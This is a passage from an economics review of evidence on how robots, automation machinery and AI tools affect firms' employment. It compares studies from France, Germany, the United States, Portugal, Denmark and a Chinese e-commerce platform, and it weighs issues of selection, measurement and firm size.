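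Adopters can also grow without taking customers from other firms if the technology creates sales that would not otherwise have happened. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, report such a case from a leading Chinese e-commerce platform, which in 2024 added generative AI to the software that sellers use to run their shops. The AI produces titles, images and videos for product pages, suggests products and suppliers, and helps with customer service. Sellers get one month free and then pay 99 yuan (about 14 dollars) a month.

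The researchers matched sellers that adopted the tools with similar sellers and compared how their business changed, focusing on those with annual sales below 5 million yuan. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent and the number of orders by 47.0 per cent. The average order was only about 3 per cent larger (1.516 / 1.470 = 1.03), so nearly all the extra revenue came from more orders. Instrumental-variable estimates confirmed the result.

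In the argument that automation creates jobs, sales rise mainly because prices fall. Here, better information also contributed. Adopters described their products more fully, and they gained most in markets where demand was hard to predict and customers often failed to find suitable products. A buyer who can't tell from a product page whether a lamp will fit may not buy one at all, so a clearer page can create a sale without taking one from another shop.

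Barwick and colleagues looked at whole product categories to find out whether the market had grown. In the categories where information had been poorest, existing sellers' sales rose, and more new sellers and products entered. They conclude that AI expanded the market and did not merely shift sales from non-adopters to adopters. But their records come from a single platform, so sales to customers who switched from high-street shops or rival platforms would also look like market growth.

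Higher sales may not raise employment. The study measures staff time per order, which fell among adopters. With 47 per cent more orders, total staff time rises only if the time per order falls by less than 32 per cent (1 − 1 / 1.47 = 0.32). Even then, a small shop might not hire anyone, because the owner and existing staff could work longer hours.

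## Separating the effect of automation from growth and from other investment

Firms that adopted robots grew faster than other firms in France, Spain, Denmark and Canada. The robots may have caused this growth, but firms may also buy robots because they are already growing. Two studies of similar firms can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one adjusts for growth that began before the firms adopted robots. They can also disagree because they count different machines as automation.

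### Growth that comes before the robots

*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023) followed 57,110 French manufacturers with more than ten employees between 1994 and 2013. Only 859 of them imported a robot. From its first import onwards, a firm's employment was about 11 per cent higher than before, relative to other firms in its industry. This simple comparison gives a similar result to the other French robot study, and Restrepo lists an earlier version of the paper among those that find growth at adopting firms.

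Much of the growth happened too early for robots to have caused it. Between five years and one year before their first robot import, adopters' employment and sales rose by 9 to 10 per cent relative to other firms. Relative employment stayed a little higher for about a year after the import and then fell back. Five years after the import, it was not significantly different from its level just before. Because of the growth before the import, the event study fails its placebo test.

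In the researchers' model, a growing firm automates because automation has a fixed cost, mainly for the engineers and managers who reorganise production, while the saving grows with output. If a robot costs 200,000 euros to install and saves 2 euros per unit, a firm that sells 20,000 units a year needs five years to recover the cost. If its orders double, it needs two and a half years, and the robot may be worth buying. The extra orders lead to both the purchase and the hiring, so anyone who compares this firm with others will wrongly attribute the hiring to the robot.

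Firms that automate differ from other firms in more than their growth. Koch and colleagues found that, among Spanish manufacturers of the same size, those whose staff were less skilled were more likely to adopt robots, presumably because they had more work that a robot could do. Bonfiglioli and colleagues base their method on a difference of this kind.

### Exposure instead of adoption

To remove the influence of orders, they measure how exposed each firm was to robots at the start of the period, whether or not it later bought any. Exposure is the product of two numbers:

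exposure = suitability of the industry × replaceable share of the firm's jobs.

An industry's suitability is the value of imported robots as a share of all capital at the other firms in that industry. The replaceable share is based on the firm's mix of 29 occupations in 1994. Each occupation has a score for how many of its detailed jobs involve work that robots can do, such as welding, painting or assembly. Unskilled industrial workers score about 0.7, skilled industrial workers just under 0.4, and drivers zero. The researchers multiply the two numbers because neither is enough alone. A firm full of assembly workers can't use robots if nobody makes them for its industry, and a car-parts maker that has outsourced its assembly has little work they could do.

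The multiplication also helps separate the effect of robots from other causes of job loss. Suppose that among wine makers, who hardly use robots, firms with many replaceable workers shrink by 1 per cent a year relative to firms with few. Something other than robots must explain this gap, perhaps a general decline in manual work. If the gap is 1.4 per cent among makers of car parts, who use many robots, the additional 0.4 percentage points are the estimated effect of robots. The method assumes that the other causes would have produced the same gap in both industries.

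The actual estimate is close to this invented one. Bonfiglioli and colleagues compare firms where 52 per cent of jobs are replaceable with firms where 20 per cent are. The gap in their employment growth is 0.36 percentage points a year wider in an industry at the 75th percentile of suitability than in one at the 25th. Over ten years, that adds up to between 3 and 4 per cent of jobs. Exposed firms were also more likely to start importing robots, and their value added per worker rose. Their sales did not rise significantly, so a scale effect did little to offset the displacement. The researchers suspect that firms kept part of the saving as higher profit margins.

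They also tested whether elastic demand protects jobs. Exposure raised sales more in sectors where customers switch easily between products, and it seems to have eliminated fewer jobs there. The point estimates imply that the job losses would disappear at a demand elasticity of about 9, between the break-even values of 6.1 and 13.8 calculated earlier. But the difference in job losses between sectors is not statistically significant, so the estimate may fall in that range by chance.

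A more serious difficulty is that almost all the firms behind the main result never imported a robot. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues drop the importers, the estimated job loss does not change. They take this as confirmation of their result, and many exposed firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, purchases that customs records do not show. Sales at exposed firms did not fall and value added per worker rose, which fits this explanation better than business stealing, in which firms lose orders to competitors with robots. Some other labour-saving change, such as moving assembly work abroad, could produce the same pattern.

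Because few firms import robots, it is also hard to estimate how a robot affects the firm that buys it. An earlier version of the paper, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2020), used exposure as an instrument for adoption. The 2023 version moves this calculation to an appendix, evidently because the estimated effect is implausibly large. It implies that adoption cuts a firm's employment by more than 40 per cent a year, because it attributes the losses at all exposed firms to the few that recorded an import. The estimate is also not significant at the 5 per cent level.

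The researchers use it only to divide up the growth gap between adopters and other firms, which is 2.4 percentage points a year. Adoption predicted by exposure contributes −2.8 points, and all other adoption contributes +5.2. The calculation shows how robots could cause job losses even though the average gap is positive, but its numbers are no more reliable than the estimate it starts from.

The result also depends on how the researchers measure suitability. When they replace French robot imports with the stock of robots in the same American sectors, the effect on employment is no longer significant. The American data are divided into only 13 manufacturing sectors, and Bonfiglioli and colleagues argue that these are too broad to separate the effect of robots from that of other things that help a sector grow. They may be right, but the finding then depends on one way of classifying industries.

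### Firms that cannot find workers

According to Bonfiglioli and colleagues, changes in demand explain the adoption that exposure does not predict. A shortage of workers can also lead a firm to automate. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2023) used a large survey of German workplaces linked to administrative employment records. Firms invested more in automation when they had trouble finding suitable staff, as measured by combining their survey answers with their actual hiring.

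A shortage of staff may be a sign of growth, since a firm with many new orders has more vacancies to fill. Benmelech and Zator therefore repeated their analysis using shortages in the surrounding area instead of at the firm, and looked separately at exporters, whose orders depend less on the local economy. The link between shortages and automation remained.

When a firm has vacancies it cannot fill, automation can take over tasks without anyone losing a job. A factory might have 100 employees and ten vacancies that it has been unable to fill for a year. If it buys robots that do the work of ten people, the vacancies disappear and employment stays at 100. The displaced task share in the single-firm formula would still be positive, because the firm now wants fewer people at the same wage. Employment can even rise if the robots allow the factory to accept orders it had been turning away.

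German firms that used robots grew by 10 percentage points more over five years than firms that did not. Benmelech and Zator say this is not a causal estimate, because adopters were also more innovative and more productive. They still infer that displacement inside adopting firms must be limited. The French results are a reason for caution, since firms there grew before they bought robots and lost ground afterwards.

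To estimate the causal effect of robots on employment, a study of Germany compared industries that added many robots with industries that added few, both in areas where firms had adopted more automation than others in their sector and in areas where they had adopted less. One more robot per thousand workers reduced employment in high-adoption areas by an estimated 0.2 per cent or so between 2005 and 2015, but this estimate is not statistically significant. It roughly doubled, though it was still imprecise, when the study used data on robots in the same industries in other European countries instead of German data. The estimate would increase like this if growing German industries buy more robots, because their growth hides part of the job loss. The overall effect is tiny in either case, at about 0.03 per cent of employment a year.

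### American firms that spend heavily on AI

Selection is at least as big a problem in research on AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, studied 21,559 American firms and found that those spending most on AI increased their headcount by about 10 per cent. Two of the three authors work at Ramp, which sells company cards and bill-payment software, and the third works at Revelio Labs, which estimates firms' headcounts from online professional profiles. Ramp's payment records show which of its customers pay AI suppliers, when they start and how much they spend.

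Data on AI spending are better evidence of adoption than an exposure score, because they record what each firm bought. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least 100 dollars on AI. The researchers class the third of adopters with the highest AI spending per employee in those three months as heavy spenders, and the rest as light spenders.

| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
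|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median growth in headcount, year before adoption | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | none | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Change in headcount, compared with later adopters | | −0.6% | +10.2% |
| Failed checks on earlier months | | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Change in headcount, compared with firms that never adopted | | +6.5% | +12.6% |
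| Failed checks on earlier months | | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

Adopters were larger than other firms and already growing faster, although the growth figure for firms that never adopted covers the year to December 2024. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of other firms. The researchers therefore prefer to compare each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. For light spenders, this comparison passes all 11 monthly checks, and the apparent gain of 6.5 per cent disappears, so the gain probably reflected growth already under way.

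For heavy spenders, 3 of the 11 checks fail, whereas chance alone would produce about one failure in 22 checks. The estimated gain also grows from 2 per cent after three months to 7 per cent after six and 21 per cent after twelve. Kharazian and colleagues interpret this as firms gradually learning to use AI, but the estimated gain would also grow if these firms were simply on a faster growth path.

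The amounts of money also suggest another cause for the rise in headcount. At a firm with 27 employees, 34 dollars per person a month comes to about 11,000 dollars a year. A 10 per cent rise in headcount is nearly three people, who would cost about 340,000 dollars a year at the average salary in this group. AI spending rises after the first three months, and a cheap tool can have large effects, so these amounts do not rule out a causal effect of AI. But a start-up that has just raised money from investors can easily hire three people and buy AI tools in the same few months. Comparing it with start-ups that adopt AI later removes lasting differences between the firms, but not the effect of the new money.

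Another weakness of the sample is that it leaves out any month in which a firm has fewer than five employees or spends less than 5,000 dollars through Ramp. A start-up that adopts AI and then fails drops out of the sample, so the estimated effect of AI on employment does not include the jobs lost when it fails.

The strongest evidence for an effect comes from the information sector, which includes software and media firms. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4 per cent, and this result passed all 11 checks. The gain was not statistically significant in any other sector. By contrast, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. Their comparison relies on approval delays, which are less closely related to a firm's growth than its decision to spend heavily on AI is.

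Ramp gains from research that draws attention to its data, and its announcement goes further than the paper's tables. The subtitle of *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) limits the claim to jobs "in the overall sense", but a comparison of firms cannot show what happens overall, because adopters may grow at the expense of competitors. Heavy spenders also employ only a small share of the workers at adopting firms. Multiplying the number of firms by their average headcount gives about 44,000 people at heavy spenders and 770,000 at light spenders, where employment did not change significantly. If each employee counted equally, the average employment effect across adopters would be close to zero.

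### What counts as automation

Better methods for dealing with selection would not end the disagreement, because researchers also measure automation in different ways.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robot imports | Purchases from abroad under one customs code | Misses robots from domestic suppliers and may include resellers |
| Imported automation machinery | Robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automatic conveyors and similar machines | A new conveyor may replace an old one |
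| All industrial equipment | The value of machinery in a firm's accounts | Includes many machines that take over no task from a worker |
| Patents | Inventions whose text fits a definition of automation | Does not show which firms use the invention |
| Survey answers | What managers report about their own firm | Depends on the wording of the question |

The narrow and broad measures barely overlap. Benmelech and Zator estimate that robots and their accessories account for about 2 per cent of capital spending in manufacturing, though up to about 15 per cent in the car industry, so a study of all equipment at a typical manufacturer is almost entirely about other machines. Survey results also depend on how robots are defined. In a 2017 German survey that defined robots loosely, half of manufacturers said they used them, far more than would meet the strict definition of an industrial robot.

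When Bonfiglioli and colleagues widen their definition of robots to include machines for lifting, handling, loading and welding, the estimated job loss halves and is no longer statistically significant. They take this as a sign that broader kinds of equipment complement workers, and they use it to explain why Aghion and colleagues found job gains at French firms. But exposure to the broader group of machines also does not significantly predict which firms start importing those machines, so the weaker result may partly reflect a poorer measure.

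### Tax breaks and subsidies for machinery

Governments sometimes make machinery cheaper for some firms than for others, which gives those firms a reason to invest that is separate from their own orders. Restrepo discusses two studies that use such policies. In one, Mark Curtis and co-authors examined American tax rules between 2001 and 2011 that let firms deduct equipment costs from taxable profits sooner. Firms that benefited invested more and employed more people than a comparison group. Their labour share did not fall, and their demand for skilled workers did not rise relative to demand for other workers. Aghion and colleagues add that the employment gains included production workers and that wages did not increase.

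Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri studied a Finnish programme that subsidised purchases of specialised machinery. Sales and employment rose at the subsidised firms, but the labour share and the mix of workers did not change.

These results differ from those for robots, where the labour share usually falls and production workers fare worse. Restrepo's explanation is that the American and Finnish firms were mostly not automating. A temporary tax break encourages a firm to buy more of the machines it already uses (investment at the intensive margin). He writes that the Finnish subsidy led firms to buy machinery for new products. In both cases a firm gets the scale effect without the displacement effect, so it grows and needs the same kinds of workers as before.

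The explanation is plausible, but it could become circular. Restrepo proposes confirming that a technology is automation by checking whether the labour share falls when firms first adopt it. If a stable labour share is enough to show that an investment was not automation, no study can find automation that leaves the labour share unchanged. Avoiding this requires separate evidence about what the machines did. Restrepo has some for Finland, where the purpose of the machinery is known, but his account of the American tax break relies more on what firms would probably do.

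### The dispute over the French instrument

The French equipment study is harder to classify. It uses improvements at a firm's existing foreign suppliers as its instrument, and these predict gains in employment. Restrepo objects that a firm can benefit from such an improvement only if it has imported this kind of equipment before. For example, a food producer that has used Dutch packing machines for years buys a better one when Dutch makers improve. The producer stopped packing by hand long ago, so the new machine displaces nobody. On this reading, the study shows the effect of further investment in tasks that are already automated (the intensive margin) and provides little evidence about the effect of automating a task for the first time.

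According to Restrepo, Aghion and colleagues instead attribute the gain in employment to a scale effect that outweighs displacement, partly because French firms sell in international markets. They can also point out that their instrument concerns imported machines that Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves classify as automation technology. That category includes robots and computer-controlled machine tools, but also automatic conveyors, which may only replace older conveyors.

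The effect on the labour share should help decide between the two readings, but accounts of it conflict. Aghion and colleagues report in their 2022 draft that labour's share of value added fell, and that firms both created and eliminated more jobs internally, as one would expect if they were reorganising production around new machines. Restrepo writes that the 2023 version found no effect on the labour share or on the share of wages going to production workers.

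The main estimates in the 2022 draft offer some support for Restrepo. Employment and sales at the French firms rose by about the same percentage and wages did not change, so the wage bill stayed about the same as a share of sales. If the firms had replaced many workers with machines, their sales should have grown faster than their employment, as happened at European robot adopters, where sales rose by about 20 per cent and employment by only 10. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small amount of displacement.

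In *The Local Labor Market Effects of Modern Manufacturing Capital*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found that French areas with more investment in modern machinery gained both jobs and higher wages. They read this as further evidence that productivity gains outweighed displacement, but more investment at the intensive margin would have the same effects, so the study does not settle which was responsible.

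Robot studies do not always distinguish firms buying their first robots from firms adding to those they have. Restrepo acknowledges this limitation in his French study with Acemoglu and Claire Lelarge. In the Netherlands, Bessen, Goos and colleagues used firms' payments to outside specialists who install automation. These payments are better for making the distinction because they come in occasional large bursts, and a firm is most likely to need such help when it reorganises production.

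The best evidence would be a list of every step in production that shows whether a person or a machine does it, before and after the investment. The US government compiled such lists for many products in the 1890s. Today researchers have them for only a few industries, including cars and semiconductors, although more firms now collect such data for their own use. Until these records are common, the French estimate is best treated as the effect of cheaper machinery, an unknown share of which automates work.

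Both positions identify a drawback of a general tax on equipment, so the disagreement matters less for tax policy than it might seem. Restrepo accepts that such a tax would discourage much investment that displaces no workers. If Aghion and colleagues are right, it would also discourage automation that adds jobs at home.

### Two definitions of an automation patent

Changing the definition of an automation patent reversed the estimated effect on employment. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann counted any patent for a technology that could carry out its function independently, and found that employment rose in American regions whose industries had more of these patents. Federica Coelli, David Dorn, David Hémous and Morten Olsen later repeated the analysis but counted a patent only if the invention could replace workers in tasks they currently do. They found that employment fell in exposed industries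 and regions between 1980 and 2010.

According to Restrepo, the main reason is that the two definitions treat computers and communications differently. Mann and Püttmann's definition labels about 90 per cent of patents in those fields as automation. For example, a device that automatically corrects errors in a data signal counts under their definition because it works without a human operator, but no employee ever corrected such errors by hand. Inventions like this can make an industry more productive, or create a new one, without displacing anyone.

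Restrepo prefers the second definition because it matches the task model, and he is right when the question is what happens when machines take over people's work. The first result still suggests that regions gained jobs from a broad group of digital inventions, most of which were not automation in the sense used here.

The choice of text to compare with a patent can matter as much as the definition. David Autor and co-authors matched patents both to the tasks in each occupation and to the job titles people in it hold. They treated a match with tasks as a sign of automation and a match with job titles as a sign of augmentation, reasoning that titles describe the service a worker provides. In Restrepo's summary, an increase of one standard deviation in patents matched to tasks was associated with 8 to 16 per cent lower employment in the occupation, while occupations with more patents matched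 to job titles grew.

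## Small firms and large firms

Studies that use the same definition of automation can still find different effects on jobs if they cover firms of different sizes. Acemoglu and colleagues found growth in hours at French firms that adopted robots, but that growth was halved when large employers were given more weight. In Portugal, small firms that automated added jobs, but large ones cut them. In Denmark, small firms that adopted AI fell behind, but large ones did not.

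### Why size could matter

Automating a task has a fixed cost, which a large firm can spread over more units. In the earlier example, a firm that sold 20,000 units a year took five years to recover the cost of the robot. A firm that sold 200,000 would recover it in six months, so the smaller firm is more likely to leave the task to people.

Fixed costs may also affect which machines each firm buys. A small firm will invest only if the machine saves a lot per unit, whereas a large firm can profit from a small saving. Machines that save little per task are the most likely to reduce employment, so if only large firms buy them, automation will appear to affect employment more favourably at small firms than at large ones.

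Small firms also have more room to grow in their market. In a common model of price competition, a firm's demand elasticity is a weighted average of the elasticity between competing products and the elasticity for the whole industry, with more weight on the industry elasticity as the firm's market share rises. If these elasticities are 8 and 1, a firm with 1 per cent of the market has a demand elasticity of 7.9, and a firm with 40 per cent has one of 5.2. The break-even value in the worked example was 6.1, so the same machine would add jobs at the first firm and remove them at the second. But few firms with 60 or 100 employees have close to 40 per cent of their market, so this argument applies mainly to very large firms.

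A large firm can find other work for its staff more easily than a small one can. If software takes over half of the bookkeeping at a firm with 2,000 employees, some bookkeepers can move to purchasing or customer service. A firm with 20 employees has few other jobs to move people into, and may drop its plan to hire a second bookkeeper.

Access to finance matters most for machinery. A small firm that cannot borrow has to buy robots out of profits, so it will tend to automate in good years, when it is also hiring. AI requires much less money up front. Economists at the European Central Bank say firms can use AI without investing in it, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026). The article reports that 60 per cent of firms with fewer than ten workers already use AI, compared with almost 90 per cent of those with 250 or more. Ramp's *Companies hire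 more after AI adoption* suggests that AI may even lower fixed costs for small firms, which often have no finance or engineering team. *Who Adopts AI* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) found that larger firms in Denmark are still more likely to adopt AI.

### A model with a fixed cost for each task

Fixed costs can explain why the labour share of American manufacturing as a whole fell by 20 percentage points between 1982 and 2012, while that of the median manufacturer rose from 71 to 74 per cent. If all firms had automated to the same extent, both shares would have fallen. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, argue that automation happened mostly at large firms. They cite a survey of 300,000 American firms, in which the largest 1 per cent of firms in an industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies, and 3 times as likely to use robots, as firms just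 above the middle of the size range.

In one model, firms differ in productivity and in the share of tasks they have automated. Each year a firm can automate more tasks by paying a fixed cost for each one. A car maker that has paid engineers to automate its welding, for example, can use the same programs in all its factories, but it must pay again to automate another process. Without this fixed cost, every firm would automate until using a machine for the next task cost as much as using a worker. With it, only firms with large sales come close to that point. They automate in bursts, after a rise in productivity has increased their sales, which fits French evidence that firms grew before they imported robots.

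When machines become cheaper, large firms automate more tasks and their labour share falls. A small firm that automates nothing new pays less for the machines it already uses, so wages make up a larger share of its costs. If labour accounts for 70 per cent of the firm's costs and machines for 30 per cent, halving the price of machines raises labour's share to 77 per cent, given the model's elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Wages across the economy also rise, which increases labour's share of the firm's costs further.

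Hubmer and Restrepo chose the fixed cost to match the survey's ratio of 1.7. They chose the improvements in machinery to match the fall in the sector's labour share and a fall of about two thirds in the quality-adjusted price of capital. They then compared the model with facts they had not used to fit it.

| Change in US manufacturing, 1982–2012 | Data | Model | Model without fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
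| Labour share of the sector (fitted) | −20 points | −20 points | −20 points |
| Labour share of the median firm | +3.0 points | −0.5 points | −20.2 points |
| Average labour share, all firms counted equally | −1.7 points | −3.9 points | −20.3 points |
| Sales share of the largest firms | +15% | +11% | −2% |

The fixed cost does not have to be large. In the model, firms' spending on it peaks at 1.9 per cent of manufacturing output.

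Hubmer and Restrepo describe these as possibility results, because they assume that cheaper capital caused the decline and then work out how much cheaper it had to become. A rival explanation is that sales moved to firms with high profit margins, whose labour share was already low. When Hubmer and Restrepo add this mechanism to the model, it plays a small role in manufacturing. In retail it accounts for 20 per cent of the decline in the labour share and 90 per cent of the increase in the largest firms' share of sales.

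The model explains labour shares and holds the total number of workers fixed, so determining whether large firms add or cut jobs when they automate requires employment data.

### Machinery and computers in Portugal

*Automation, Firm size and Skill Groups* (Tiedtke, 2025) combines Portuguese employee records, company accounts and customs records for 2004 to 2021. Portugal makes almost no automation machinery, so imports are a better measure of adoption there than in France. The imports include robots, computer-controlled machine tools, 3D printers, connected sensors and data-processing machines. Data-processing machines, a customs category that consists largely of computers, make up 40 to 50 per cent of the total value, and robots make up very little.

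Purchases of this kind are rare and large. On average, a firm's biggest year accounts for about 75 per cent of everything it imports. Tiedtke treats that year as the automation event and compares 14,720 adopters with firms that automated later. Small firms have 1 to 49 employees in the year before the event, and large firms have 50 or more.

Five years after the event, hours of work had risen by 21 per cent at small firms and fallen by 25 per cent at large ones, relative to later adopters. (Tiedtke gives 19 and 30 per cent because he treats changes in logarithms as percentages.) Four fifths of the adopters were small, so hours at the average adopter rose by about 10 per cent. But large firms employ most of the workers. When Tiedtke weights firms by their hours of work, he finds a fall of about 16 per cent, averaged over the year of the event and the next five. He argues that this may explain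 why some Dutch studies, which use weights, found job losses. Laura Bisio and co-authors found a similar contrast between small and large firms in Italy.

The effects on skill groups are unusual too. Small firms added the most hours for less educated workers, blue-collar workers and those in routine manual jobs. Large firms cut the hours of most groups, with the largest cuts for scientists, engineers and other technical professionals. Humlum found the opposite at Danish firms that adopted robots, where technical workers gained and production workers lost. Both results may be right, because robots make up very little of the Portuguese imports. Tiedtke also considered whether firms had trained less educated workers for more demanding jobs, but spending on training did not rise.

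Regression to the mean could produce part of the contrast between small and large firms. Suppose two firms normally have 50 employees, but in the year before they automate one has 52 and the other 48. The first counts as large and will probably shrink, and the second counts as small and will probably grow, even if automation has no effect. The comparison group adds to the problem because it includes firms that automated later. A firm that grew from 40 employees in 2008 to 60 before automating in 2015 counts as large, so its growth makes the large firms that automated in 2008 look worse.

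Tiedtke therefore repeated the analysis using each firm's size in its first year in the data. The contrast remained, though somewhat weaker. When he divided firms into five size groups, the effect became steadily more negative from the smallest to the largest. There are signs of slight regression to the mean before the event, since in earlier years small adopters' hours were 1 to 3 per cent higher than in the year just before it, and large adopters' hours were about 3 per cent lower. These differences are too small to explain the 21 per cent rise at small adopters and the 25 per cent fall at large ones.

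Growth unrelated to automation is a more serious problem for the result on small firms, because a small firm that hires ten office workers also buys ten computers. Customs records may exaggerate the link between purchases and growth, because firms had to report purchases from other EU countries only above a threshold (350,000 euros a year in 2015). A firm may therefore first appear in the records just as it expands. Young firms also tend to grow quickly, and among small firms more than 15 years old the gain was not statistically significant. These problems may inflate the gains at small firms, but they do not explain the losses at large ones.

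### AI at Danish firms

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found the losses at small firms instead, in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank. They combined an official survey that has asked Danish firms about AI since 2022 with a monthly register of every wage payment in the country. This let them identify firms that first used AI in 2023 and track their employment until late 2025. The share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15 to 43 per cent over those years, almost entirely because of tools that generate text and code.

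Firms that adopt AI are larger than other firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Bonin and colleagues therefore estimate each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, extend it, and measure how far the firm's later employment differs from it. They then compare this difference between adopters and firms in the same industry that report no AI use. A firm can fall below its trend without shrinking. For example, a firm that had 50 employees in January 2023 and had been growing by 6 per cent a year would have about 60 by the end of 2025 if it stayed on trend. If it has 51, it is 15 per cent below trend.

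Relative to non-adopters, adopters were about 6 per cent below their earlier path after two years and 11 per cent below it by late 2025. The whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which were about 15 per cent below. Large adopters stayed on their path. Small adopters in the middle of the growth range also grew less than similar non-adopters, so a few collapsing firms do not explain the average. But the fastest-growing small adopters kept pace with the fastest-growing non-adopters.

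The adopters hired less but did not lose more of their existing staff. The number of employees who had been with the firm for less than two years fell about 24 per cent below its expected path. Young university graduates were affected most. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was 25 per cent below its expected path, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. Large adopters also moved employment from exposed to other occupations while keeping their total headcount. This is consistent with large firms finding other work for their staff, but it does not show that the same people changed jobs. A firm would get the same result if an accounts clerk left and it hired a driver instead of a new clerk.

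Wages did not change at adopters relative to other firms. An earlier presentation of the study, *Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), points out that the design could miss a change in wages. If AI lowers translators' pay at all firms, comparing adopters with non-adopters will not show the fall.

Bonin and colleagues explicitly do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. They think firms probably decide on AI and employment as parts of one strategy. For instance, a firm that wants to cut costs may freeze hiring and buy AI tools in the same month.

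Extending each firm's path is also open to doubt because 2021 and 2022 included the recovery from the pandemic. If future adopters grew unusually fast in those years, they would later fall short of their extended paths even without AI, and the gap would widen steadily, as it does in the data. Adopters and non-adopters both followed their paths closely before 2023, but this is weak evidence for the method because the researchers fitted the paths to those years. The concentration of the shortfall in exposed occupations is better evidence that AI played a role, although firms that had hired too many office staff in 2021 would show the same pattern.

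The estimates also vary with the version of the study and the data used. The estimated shortfall after two years was about 8 per cent in the June 2026 presentation and 6 per cent in the September paper. In June, the decline also appeared when the researchers gave large employers more weight, which is hard to reconcile with the later finding of no decline at large adopters. With annual company accounts instead of monthly payrolls, the range of uncertainty is −8 to +5 per cent.

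However, Humlum and Vestergaard found no such decline among young workers in Denmark, and Kharazian reports that entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent at the US firms that spent the most on AI, which were small on average.

### Why the two studies differ

| | Portugal (Tiedtke) | Denmark (Bonin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Imported machinery, computers and sensors | AI, increasingly for text and code |
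| Period | 2004–2021 | Adoption in 2023, employment to late 2025 |
| Measure of adoption | Year of largest import | Survey answer |
| Comparison | Firms that automated later | Firms without AI in the same industry, each measured against its own path |
| "Small" | 1–49 employees | Under 100 full-time equivalents |
| Small adopters | +21% after five years | −15% by late 2025 |
| Large adopters | −25% after five years | No significant change |
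| Workers who did worst | Technical professionals at large firms | Young graduates and exposed occupations |

Different definitions of "small" probably explain little of the difference between the Danish and Portuguese results. Firms with 50 to 99 employees count as large in Portugal and small in Denmark, so the results would be compatible if those firms alone caused the Danish shortfall. But even if they made up a third of small Danish adopters, they would have to be 45 per cent below their path to produce an average shortfall of 15 per cent. Bonin and colleagues could test this by reporting results for firms with fewer than 50 employees.

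Time since adoption does not explain why the studies differ either. Two years after adoption, large Portuguese firms had already lost about 14 per cent of their hours, while large Danish adopters were still on their earlier trend. Access to foreign customers is also unlikely to explain the Portuguese pattern, because Tiedtke found that pattern among both exporters and non-exporters.

The technology may better explain the difference between the two studies. Both find that highly educated workers lost ground relative to others, but in Portugal small firms expanded their manual work, which chatbots do not make cheaper. However, Tiedtke also found gains at small firms for data-processing machines, using data that end before ChatGPT appeared, so the difference is not simply between machines and information technology.

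Fixed costs may explain why the technology matters. Machinery is expensive enough that small firms buy it only when it saves a lot, and large savings create room for a scale effect. AI is so cheap to try that small firms can adopt it for a small saving, or before they know whether it saves anything. About half of the Danish adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of European firms, found that AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average and most at medium and large firms, with no short-run change in employment. Small savings would explain why small Danish adopters held back on hiring without growing, but this is a conjecture. Testing it would require data on costs and sales for adopters of each size, and the Danish company accounts ran only to 2024 when the researchers presented their work.

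Researchers could more easily test whether large firms protect employees' jobs by reassigning them with the Danish register, which follows individual employees from month to month. Neither study's main comparison isolates the role of finance, which is probably minor for AI subscriptions.

### Adoption and the decline in exposed industries

The Danish shortfall is too small to affect national employment much. If small adopters employed 3 per cent of all workers, a shortfall of 15 per cent would lower total employment by less than half a per cent, even if nobody found work elsewhere. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, said that people who might have joined these firms seem to have found other jobs (Xinhua, *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI*, 2026).

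Employment fell in the industries most exposed to AI, relative to other industries. Bonin and colleagues attribute about a quarter of this decline to AI adopters shrinking more than other firms in their industry. The rest arose because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking, whether or not they used AI. If exposed industries lost 4 per cent of their jobs relative to others, adoption would account for only about 1 percentage point, but anyone who compared industries by exposure alone would attribute all 4 to AI.

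AI's true contribution may be larger or smaller than a quarter, however. Firms without AI may have shrunk because they lost orders to competitors that use it, and the split would count those losses in the other three quarters. It would also count jobs that adopters would have cut even without AI as losses from adoption.

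## From single firms to regions and whole economies

Firms that do not automate may shrink because others do, so adding up the growth of the firms that automate does not give the effect on a whole country. To estimate that effect, economists have compared regions, industries and countries, but their results differ too. One more robot seems to have removed about six jobs from the surrounding area in the United States, but none in Germany.

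### What a comparison of firms leaves out

If firms with robots grow by 10 per cent relative to firms without them, national employment may rise, fall or stay the same, because the comparison cancels out anything that affects both groups equally. Restrepo argues that such comparisons entirely miss the forces that matter most for national wages and employment.

Comparing firms that adopt robots with firms that do not misses some of automation's effects on the wider economy. Part of the productivity effect occurs at firms without robots, some of which hire more workers when robots make goods cheaper. Their hiring makes the adopters' growth look smaller by comparison, although robots caused both. If displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere and push down pay, labour also becomes cheaper for every employer. The comparison also does not show whether a welder who leaves an adopter finds similar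 work, takes a worse-paid job or stops working.

Restrepo also thinks economists give the demand elasticity too much weight when discussing the whole economy, because sales that move between firms with the same mix of workers need not change total labour demand. This argument is convincing for an economy without foreign trade. But sales won from foreign firms add jobs at home, as Aghion and colleagues argue for France, so the elasticity still matters for a single country.

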